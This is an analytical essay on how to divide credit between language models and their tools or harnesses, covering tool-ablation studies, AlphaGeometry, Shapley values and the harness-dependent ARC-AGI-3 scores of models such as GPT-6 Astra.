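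That proposal doesn't suit Hanoi. A solver that understood the method perfectly but made rare slips would produce the same sharp drop under the formula *p*<sup>*m*</sup>, which Utsho and colleagues also give. To tell such a solver from one that doesn't understand the method, a tester has to look at the location and type of the errors. The prompt in *LEAD* (2026) makes this easier by requiring the position of every disk after each move, so a checker can tell whether the solver chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

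These tests do not include the models released in the second half of 2026, so they can't show how many disks the current leading models could manage without tools. To make scores comparable, testers would have to report the number of disks, the token limit and whether the harness carried the position forward.

### Gary Marcus and the symbolic half of the system

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks are not enough for reliable reasoning, welcomed the Apple study in his newsletter in June 2025. He conceded that people have similar limits and that many make mistakes with eight disks. He didn't think this excused the models, because people build computers partly to do accurately what people do badly, and a conventional program solves Hanoi easily.

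The concession matters because the Apple study had no human baseline, an omission Khan and colleagues criticise. A fair comparison would also have to specify what aids the human players could use. A person with a wooden set can always see where the disks are, which is the information MAKER's harness supplies for each move. Someone who had to dictate 255 moves with their eyes shut would be closer to Apple's conditions.

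When critics pointed out that models could solve the puzzles with code, Marcus took it as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, such as Python. He argued that if a language model needs Python to solve Hanoi reliably, the result shows the strength of the combination, not of the language model by itself.

The critics answer that the language model wrote the code. Khan and colleagues argue that a model without an interpreter has to write out thousands of steps that a capable problem solver would naturally give to a machine. On this view, the interpreter is an ordinary computer, and the neural network did the intelligent part of the work.

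Song and colleagues' results support part of each position. Without Python, no model reached nine disks even with correct code, so the symbolic part was necessary. But the neural part mattered as well, because in Blocks World one model got a perfect score with the same interpreter while another succeeded one time in five. Marcus could also claim MAKER as neurosymbolic, since conventional software counts its votes. If that is enough to qualify, however, the term covers almost every product built around a language model and is no longer much use for deciding which part deserves the credit.

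### A proof that an interpreter adds something

Lin and Xu's *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (August 2025) approached the question mathematically. It compares the solutions a model can reach by writing text alone with those it can reach when paired with an interpreter. A solution here means the whole record of an attempt, including anything the tool returns. A solution counts as reachable if its probability is at least some small threshold ε, since one with a one-in-a-trillion chance is of no practical use.

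Their first theorem is that, for some problems and some threshold, a model paired with a tool can reach everything the text-only model can, and more. The first half of the proof is simple, because the paired model can always write the same text without using the tool.

For the second half, Lin and Xu use an imaginary device from cryptography called a random oracle. Given a new input, it returns a string of *m* random bits, and if it receives the same input again, it returns the same string. There is no pattern to learn, so a model that can't consult the oracle has to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly is 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. Lin and Xu assume that both sides contain the same model. For a solution *y* that includes the oracle's answer,

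*P*<sub>text only</sub>(*y*) = *P*<sub>pair</sub>(*y*) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>

If the pair produces the solution 90% of the time and the string has 20 bits, the text-only model produces it less than once in a million attempts. At any threshold between those two probabilities, the solution is within reach of the pair but not the model.

This part of the proof applies little to Hanoi, which is nearly the opposite of a random oracle. The rules determine every move, so a model that made no mistakes could work out the whole solution in text. The theorem better describes a tool that supplies information the model can't derive, and Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to web search.

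Their second theorem, which is closer to the dispute, concerns strategies that fit within a fixed token budget. A program that checks ten million numbers in a loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model that writes out every check needs more tokens as the problem grows. However large the budget, some problem will be too big to work through this way, while the program still fits.

Apple's token limit would not have prevented a full list of Hanoi moves until 13 disks, so the theorem can't explain why models failed at eight. The theorem also depends on where the output goes, because Lin and Xu include the tool's output in the token count. If Python prints a million moves and the harness returns them all to the model, the list uses about ten million tokens, as many as if the model had written it. The program saves tokens only if its output goes straight to the checker, or if the question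 has a short answer, such as which peg holds the smallest disk after move 700,000.

Lin and Xu present their result as a proof that tools expand a language model's capabilities. But the proof compares the same model with and without tools, so the model itself can't have improved. In the terms Vihvelin uses for people, the model and its tools together have a wider ability, while the model's narrow abilities are unchanged.

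Lin and Xu assume in the theorem that the model can recognise what to ask the oracle and ask for it correctly. The 90% in the example stands for this skill. If the model never called the oracle, or sent it the wrong input, the pair would have no better chance than the model alone. The proof doesn't show that any particular model has this skill.

They looked for it in experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small model they trained further to solve mathematics problems with Python. On 512 difficult competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, the model with Python solved 82.0% at least once, compared with 68.4% for the text-only version. It gained 15.4% of the problems and lost 1.8% that the text-only version had solved. The losses show that a model may not ignore its tool in practice, even if it could.

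In some of the solutions, the model did much more than hand over arithmetic. One problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers *m* and *n*, up to 100, for which a polygon inside a circle can have *m* sides of one length and *n* of another. The model turned the geometry into an equation, found that it had no neat solution, and wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign that would reveal a root. Python ran the tests and returned 940, but the model had supplied the equation and the reason for testing it that way.

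Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved by standard computation. Even on the problems rated least computational, the model with Python led by about nine percentage points after 256 attempts. This suggests that it used code to explore ideas as well as to calculate. But the model with Python had also received extra training, while the comparison model was the original Qwen3-8B. The lead could come from the training or the tool, and separating their effects would require testing the retrained model with its interpreter switched off.

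## Experiments that take the tool away

Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison missing from Lin and Xu's experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking to work with Python and tested the resulting model, TRICE-30B, with and without the interpreter. Across five sets of competition problems, the original model averaged 67.1% without Python. The trained model averaged 72.8% without Python and 81.9% with it. Of the 14.8-point gain, 5.7 points came from changes to the model and 9.1 from the interpreter. On the hardest set, TRICE-30B solved none of the problems without Python and 16.7% of them with it.

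Researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation. They remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much the score changes. A full set of ablations for a model and a tool takes four runs.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone | What the model can do without help |
| Tool with a trivial or weaker model | How much the tool does for any caller |
| Model and tool together | What the system can do |
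| Model and tool together, with the tool's output withheld | Whether the model needs the result, or only benefits from writing the request |

The second run needs a substitute for the model because most tools, including calculators, do nothing until something calls them. The substitute could be a smaller model, a fixed rule or a random choice. In the last run, the model writes its request as usual but gets back a blank. If its score stays high, it must be getting the answers some other way, perhaps by thinking the problem through as it writes the code.

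### Two models that work on images

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests two small models, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, that answer questions about images. Both can write Python code to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation. One question was what a glove in a picture of street food was made of. The tool-using model wrote code that loaded the same picture and displayed it again, and then it answered. A model without tools answered correctly straight away.

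The tests covered 15 benchmarks of photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics. Guo and colleagues compared each model with two alternatives that had no tools. One was the same model with a prompt that forbade it to write code. The other was a separate model that they trained on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, after rewriting the examples to remove every tool call. At least one alternative solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

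These figures favor the condition without tools, which gets two attempts at each problem, one of them by a different model. Guo and colleagues also make a stricter comparison between each model with its tools and the same model without them, using only the questions on which the model called a tool.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
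| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

By this measure, DeepEyesV2 could solve without tools about 85% of the problems it solved with them, not 93.2%. But using tools also made as many right answers wrong as it made wrong answers right. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

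Thyme's 96.0% is less informative than it looks because Thyme rarely used its tools. On the same set of questions, DeepEyesV2 called a tool on more than 28,000 and Thyme on only 804. Thyme worked without a tool in both runs on all the other questions, so the results unsurprisingly mostly agreed.

Guo and colleagues also withheld the tools' output. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 normally scored 88.1%. It scored 87.1% when the record kept its code but left the result blank, and 80.2% when the record kept the result but not the code. The code therefore mattered more than its result. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models learned the routine of calling tools better than they learned when a result would change the answer. Writing the code may still have helped DeepEyesV2 work out what the chart showed, in which case the model did almost all of the useful work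 itself.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to use a tool that crops and enlarges parts of an image, and tested them with and without it at regular intervals during training. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training made the tool less harmful to the models' performance, but did little to help them use it to correct their own mistakes.

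Ma and colleagues separate the effects of calling a tool from the effects of having one available. A description of the tool in the model's input can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool. This may be why the untrained Qwen model did worse with Python available, even though the model almost never called it.

Guo and colleagues note that these findings do not mean tools are useless in general. The result depends heavily on the questions. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were ones that neither alternative could solve, but on a benchmark of reading printed text the figure was only 0.7%. If a model can already read the text in a picture, enlarging it won't help much. TRICE-30B, tested on problems that are hard to solve in text, gained far more from Python. The study does show that a correct answer after a tool call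 is not enough to conclude, as people often do, that the model needed the tool.

### When calling a tool costs accuracy

For DeepEyesV2, the gains and losses from tools roughly cancelled out. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found much larger losses in another case, and called the loss caused by the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". They gave models a calculator and school mathematics problems, most with distracting information added. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 90.72% right by reasoning in text, but only 76.60% with the calculator. To find the source of the loss, the researchers added the parts of the calling procedure one at a time.

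| Condition | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 90.72% | |
| Prompt in the style used for tool calls, but no tool | 86.76% | −3.96 |
| Tool calls allowed, but no useful output | 48.84% | −37.92 |
| Working calculator | 76.60% | +27.76 |

A working calculator raises the model's score by 27.76 points compared with a broken one, but having a calculator at all lowers it by 14.12 points compared with plain reasoning. The 27.76-point gain mostly reflects recovery from errors that the calling procedure introduced. The working calculator corrected 780 answers that were wrong with the broken one, and the model had got 744 of those right by reasoning in text.

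The third condition probably exaggerates how much calling a tool hurts performance, because a calculator that returns nothing useful may disrupt a model's work in ways that a working one doesn't. But the overall loss of 14.12 points doesn't depend on that condition.

The tax appears even without distracting information in the input, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem that arises when there is some. On the original problems, which had no distractions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 93.2% by reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a gap at least as large as the one with distractions. Bad arithmetic wasn't the main cause. When the researchers rigged the calculator to return the correct final answer, the model still scored only 82.24%, below its score without the calculator.

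The two Qwen models failed most often by stopping after too few calculations. Zhang and colleagues added a small program that decided when to make the model continue, and a step where the model reviewed its work. On separate test problems, this raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 50.6% to 74.9%, still below the roughly 83% it scored by reasoning in text. Much of the tax therefore came from how the harness and the model worked together, and a better harness could remove that part. Harnesses can make an even larger difference. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, one model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such gains in programming tasks as closing the gap between what a model can do and what it does.

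The tax also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, GPT-4.1 mini scored 87.06% without tools and 86.44% with them. The models in this study were small or already dated in 2026, and a calculator adds little on simple school problems. TRICE-30B, which was trained to use its tool and tested on much harder problems, did better with it.

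### AlphaGeometry and the choice of substitute

In the studies so far, the tool could do nothing without a model to call it, but the tool in AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems, can solve many problems by itself. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with this tool, a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to derive every fact it can.

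The engine first tries to find a proof alone. If it can't, the language model adds a new point to the diagram and the engine tries again. For example, if the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. A line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle in half, and the engine can show that the halves are congruent.

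Trinh and colleagues tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine with its own trained model) | 25 |

The engine alone solves 14 of the 25 problems that AlphaGeometry solves. Adding the language model therefore gains 11 problems over the engine alone. The gain is ten over the engine with GPT-4 and seven over the engine with the human-written rules. The comparison with GPT-4 also shows that a general language model was not enough to match AlphaGeometry's model, which had trained on 100 million computer-generated proofs, with extra practice on those that needed new points.

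Later work reduced the model's apparent contribution. Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and solves it by algebra. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) got it to solve 15. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 on a laptop, with no neural network. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry system together solved 27. So once Wu's method is available, the language model adds six problems instead of 11.

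Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tried the simplest substitute, adding points at random. With their own engine, this solved 25 of 30 problems. They credit AlphaGeometry with only 24 because they found a mistake in one of its proofs. On a harder set of 409 problems, random points solved 204 and AlphaGeometry solved 177. Simple rules for choosing promising points, such as places where several lines meet, solved 28 of the 30 problems and 263 of the 409.

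Duan and colleagues replaced the suggestions of AlphaGeometry's language model with random points, but they also built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, so it could test many more points in the same time. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model was no better than random guessing. A fair comparison would test the model's suggestions and random points in the same engine, with the same number of attempts. If the model's suggestions then solved more problems, they would be better than chance. The experiment does show that a fast engine can make up for poor suggestions, which makes AlphaGeometry's score weaker evidence that its language model was especially good at geometry.

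### Dividing the credit

Another problem with removing parts one at a time is that the losses may not add up to the system's score. Suppose a model alone solves 30% of a set of problems, a tool alone solves none, and together they solve 90%. Removing the tool lowers the score by 60 points and removing the model lowers it by 90, for a total of 150. The total exceeds 90 because 60 of the points require both parts and so are counted twice.

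The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It assigns each part the amount it adds when the system is built one part at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order | Model adds | Tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then tool | 30 | 60 |
| Tool first, then model | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 30 |

If *v* is the score of a given combination, the model's share is

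½ [*v*(model) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(model and tool) − *v*(tool)]

which here is ½ × 30 + ½ × 90 = 60. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which uses the method to compare an AI system's tools, gives the properties that make this the only fair division:

- The shares add up to the whole score.
- Parts that contribute equally get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the score gets nothing.
- When two tests are added together, so are the shares.

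These properties are reasonable, but they don't settle which order matters in practice. A company that already has a model and is deciding whether to buy a tool cares only about the first row of the table, where the tool adds 60 points. The second row starts with the tool and then adds the model, which may not match a decision anyone has to make.

The shares also don't measure what the model or the tool can do alone. The model's share is 60 points although it solves only 30% of the problems alone, and the tool's share is 30 points although it solves none. Suppose that in another pair the model alone solves 60%, the tool alone solves a different 30%, and together they solve 90%. The Shapley values are again 60 and 30, but this model solves twice as many problems without help as the first one. Finding out what a model can do alone therefore requires looking at the run without tools.

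The method needs many more runs when a system has more parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: tool use, planning instructions, memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts to review its own work. With a small Llama model on HotpotQA, scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning instructions had −0.029, meaning planning instructions lowered the score on average. Tool use alone scored 0.233 over ten repetitions, while all five additions together scored 0.177.

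Liu reports that tool use accounted for 70% of the total value. This figure does not divide credit between the tool and the language model, because the model was present in all 32 combinations and was not assigned a share. The total also adds up the sizes of the effects regardless of sign, so it includes the harm done by planning and memory.

The choice of substitute affects Shapley values, as it does simpler comparisons. Suppose AlphaGeometry's language model would solve nothing without the engine, just as GPT-4 solved nothing. If the alternative to the model is no suggestions at all, the model's share of the 25 problems is 5.5 and the engine's is 19.5. If the alternative is the set of human-written rules, the model's share falls to 3.5 and the engine's rises to 21.5, even though the system and its 25 proofs are the same.

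## ARC-AGI-3, where one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A model's score can change a great deal even when no calculator, geometry engine or other tool is added or removed. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 99.9% in another. It had no code interpreter or web search in either test. The tests differed in how much of its own earlier thinking the model could keep.

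### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet founded in 2024. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the shapes are or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

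*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09. Small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels some controls change several tiles at once. The player has to learn all of these rules by clicking.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The sets differ in difficulty, so scores on different sets are not comparable.

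A model's basic score on a level is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

where *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is the number made by a typical person who completed the level. If the person took 10 moves and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%. At 100 moves it would score 1%, though in official tests ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. Since *h* leaves out anyone who failed the level, an average person would score less than 100%.

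Only moves in the game count, not reasoning, tool calls or retries outside it. A model could simulate a game for an hour, make one move and have only that move counted. ARC Prize chose this measure because it shows how much experience of a game a player needs to learn it. It publishes the cost of each test beside the score but doesn't combine the two. This choice of measure matters more once a model can run code, because it can try thousands of plans in a program and play only the best one.

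### ARC Prize's case against harnesses

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set. Researchers had already built harnesses that did far better on some public games, but ARC Prize kept such results off its official leaderboard because it did not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for this one test. To illustrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. All of this harness's success comes from the people who prepared it, as with Block's machine and its taped conversations.

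In a more realistic example, a team at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. The harness let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of another game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough, and that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to new ones.

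The results support the conclusion about grids and controls better than the one about new games. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team had worked with, so the harness did help on a new game, TR87, but the two results together show that its help was unreliable.

Chollet had set out the idea behind the policy in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A developer can give a program almost any skill by writing knowledge into it or by training it on enough examples. A chess program can therefore beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts, and its victories mostly reflect what its developers knew. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills that nobody prepared it for. In simplified form, the credit a system earns on a task is

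difficulty of what is new to it / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems finish a maze game in the same number of moves. One uses a maze-solving routine that an engineer added after playing the public games, while the other works everything out during play. Their benchmark scores are equal, but the first system earns less credit because it started with more built-in knowledge. The scoring formula doesn't account for that difference. ARC Prize tries to account for it through its rules, by keeping most games private and excluding harnesses that people designed for the games.

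Built-in knowledge can also be in a model's trained parameters, where it would remain after a harness was removed. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of the benchmark, which represents colours as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the number-to-colour mapping, yet the model used the correct mapping in its reasoning. Its training data probably included many such puzzles.

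*ARC-AGI-3* also accepts that the boundary between model and harness changes over time. Outside researchers first prompted models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. ARC Prize expected companies to build the best general ideas from harness research into their models too. Once a company does this, the official test counts the idea as part of the model.

### A harness that deleted the model's reasoning

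The official test also needed a harness to show the model each grid and pass on its moves. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that this harness was lowering its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to two features of the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning the model had written before choosing it. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations.

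OpenAI reran the 25 public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages, a technique called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so we can't tell which one mattered more.

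The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* lists the 38.3% beside a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private set. There is no simple way to correct for the difference. In March, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones, but its *Official Testing Policy* now calls them harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private set when it used the official harness on both.

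Chollet responded that a harness is not allowed if someone made it to solve the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He said general settings are acceptable if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

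By this standard, keeping a model's reasoning is fair because the setting contains nothing about the games and OpenAI uses it in ordinary products. The purpose of a harness also matters. A Python tool for searching past moves might contain no facts about any game and still be off limits because its makers developed it for this test. This is because a person who knows the games passes on some knowledge of what works by choosing which tools to supply.

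### The table for GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private set with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can keep notes only in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these keep the private reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six reasoning settings.

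| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two columns come from harnesses that differ in memory, and they shouldn't be read as scores without and with tools. ARC Prize's policy is to leave code execution and web search off unless it declares otherwise, though it acknowledged in March that it can't see everything that happens on a company's servers.

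With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best Standard score. Better memory also lowered the cost of the test, from $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7% to $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9%, probably because the model had to repeat less of its reasoning.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model with its private reasoning off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

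OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score at launch. News reports often compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this comparison, and says the fair one is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The Adapter can't play a game by itself, and it helps a weaker model much less. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash won only nine of the 25 public games with its own Provider Adapter, and none with the Standard harness. Astra's 99.9% therefore required both a very capable model and a harness that let the model remember.

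### What the extra memory does

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested when forgetting matters. In each of 200 episodes, a small OpenAI model was given a fact early on and later had to pick it from ten options. It was right every time when the whole history was available, but in only 15 episodes when the harness dropped the early messages, about what guessing would achieve. In another version, the model could look the fact up again, and it did so and got all 200 right.

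The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are more like the fact the model couldn't look up. The screen doesn't show them, so a player who forgets a conclusion has to work it out again from whatever record remains or spend more moves on experiments. Because the score depends on the square of the move ratio, repeating experiments lowers it sharply.

Lencevicius then changed the official harness piece by piece, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

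| What the harness does | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Invites notes and drops the oldest messages (close to Standard) | 9.2% |
| Invites notes and summarises old messages | 63.1% |
| Summarises old messages without inviting notes | 36.3% |
| Summarises old messages and keeps private reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 71.8% |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, without the model seeing any of its earlier private reasoning. If this holds more widely, much of the Adapter's advantage comes from text that anyone could read. But each figure comes from one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already large. Two runs of one game with the near-Standard harness scored 58.2% and 18.1%, so chance alone can produce big differences.

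### Is memory part of the player?

The people ARC Prize tested had no scratchpad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person playing under the Standard conditions would forget her reasoning after every move and have to continue from the record of the game and her own notes, much like Otto with his notebook. The Provider Adapter gives the model something closer to Inga's memory.

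This is a good reason to treat kept reasoning differently from a calculator. A calculator gives the model an answer it didn't work out, while kept reasoning gives it only its own earlier conclusions, right or wrong. We wouldn't say that a person had help with a puzzle because she remembered her last idea. A summary is a little different because choosing what to keep is part of the work, so it matters whether the model or another program chooses.

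If a model is strictly the trained network, though, all memory between moves belongs to the harness. Even the Standard harness stores the model's replies and sends them back with the next grid. Without that record of earlier moves, a model could hardly learn a game at all, so both the 62.7% and the 99.9% are scores of a model and harness together. The argument is about how much memory that combined system should have.

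Later results also show that a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026, without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores by harness from the foundation's announcement of 4 December. The table combines the two sources, on the assumption that the 97.72% came from the Provider Adapter, since Fable 5.2's Standard score was much lower.

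| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the Adapter but is about 11 points behind Fable 5.2 with the Standard harness, so which company appears to have the better model depends on the harness. The Adapter scores are also so close to the maximum that they are not much help in judging which model is better.

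### Solvers that Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also ran Astra outside the official tests, in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. Astra built a new set of programs for each game. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one that included the rules of combat and another that modelled the patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

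ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. This caution is especially important under the scoring rule because Astra could test a plan in its own copy of the game without using a move, while a person had to imagine the plan or use moves to try it.

Astra did something similar in the tests without an interpreter. It kept notes in a compact notation it had made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two mechanisms in a game. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it vindicating that an OpenAI product was building explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, though he wanted to know how robust the ability was. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, he had pointed to Python as the symbolic half of the system, but here the model both wrote the symbols and worked through them.

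By Chollet's reasoning, a tool should count differently if the model made it. If an engineer supplies a maze solver, the engineer's knowledge has to be discounted, but if Astra writes one after meeting the maze, it has gained that knowledge during the test, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Astra's programs are also better evidence than the ones models wrote for the Tower of Hanoi, because Astra could only have learned how these particular patrols move by playing, even though route-finding is a textbook exercise.

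Who wrote the program doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what a model can work out in text, because Python carries out the search either way. College Board similarly makes students delete algebra programs from their calculators, no matter who wrote them.

Self-made tools also blur the distinction between tools and memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the ARC Prize competition, which allows agents to run code. The agent keeps files of rules it has confirmed, ideas it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. It wrote the scripts itself, but people designed the setup that let it save them. Each saved script records something the agent has learned and can also be run as a tool. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model, though Frieder credits many design and training choices for the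 result.

### Can a model build its own harness?

If models could also design that arrangement, there would be less human knowledge to discount. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each attempt, the model used a general programming harness that people had supplied to build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, then played five games through the new harness. It could read the records of those games and revise its code twice. The researchers tested every version on 20 other public games that the model had never used for feedback. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 attempts.

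The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Those that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6% and 97.6%. But a model that could build a good harness could not necessarily improve it. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 points on the others (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the revisions may not have helped on the new games on average. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses got better on those games and 12 got worse.

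Every model always changed its harness, although the instructions allowed leaving it unchanged. When the researchers instead picked whichever version had done best on the practice games, the average gain on the new games rose to 4.5 points. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

Some models also played through harnesses that other models had built. Harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not raise the scores of Terra and Luna, two other OpenAI models. Even Sol scored near zero with harnesses built by a Claude Sonnet model. Making a tool and using it well are therefore separate abilities, and a high score with a self-made harness is evidence of both.

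People were still better than most of the models at building harnesses. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40% on the 20 games with the harnesses it had built and revised. With Tycho, a harness that researchers developed, the same model at the same setting scored 100% on every public game. Lehmann and Vahdati warn against crediting Tycho's designers with the difference of about 60 points. The Tycho researchers used all the public games when choosing their final design, and their system consulted the model far more often during play.

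Astra may gain very little from building its own harness. It scored 99.9% on the semi-private set with only the Provider Adapter, and there is no sign that the harnesses it designed did better on the public games. Some models may also have seen the public games in training, which would make a good harness easier to write. So the study is strong evidence that Astra can write working software for these games, but it does little to show that Astra needs that software.

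### The case for each official score

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common interface that contains all the information a player needs. The model must decide what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. The model's notes are visible, so outsiders can check what it carried forward, whereas the Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read. The leading models also still get different scores on the Standard harness.

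The weakness of this case is that a common interface can affect models unequally. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages and to rely on having those messages on the next turn. A model that usually explains its thinking in its visible replies loses less under the Standard harness, even if it is no better at learning games. Some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from different writing habits.

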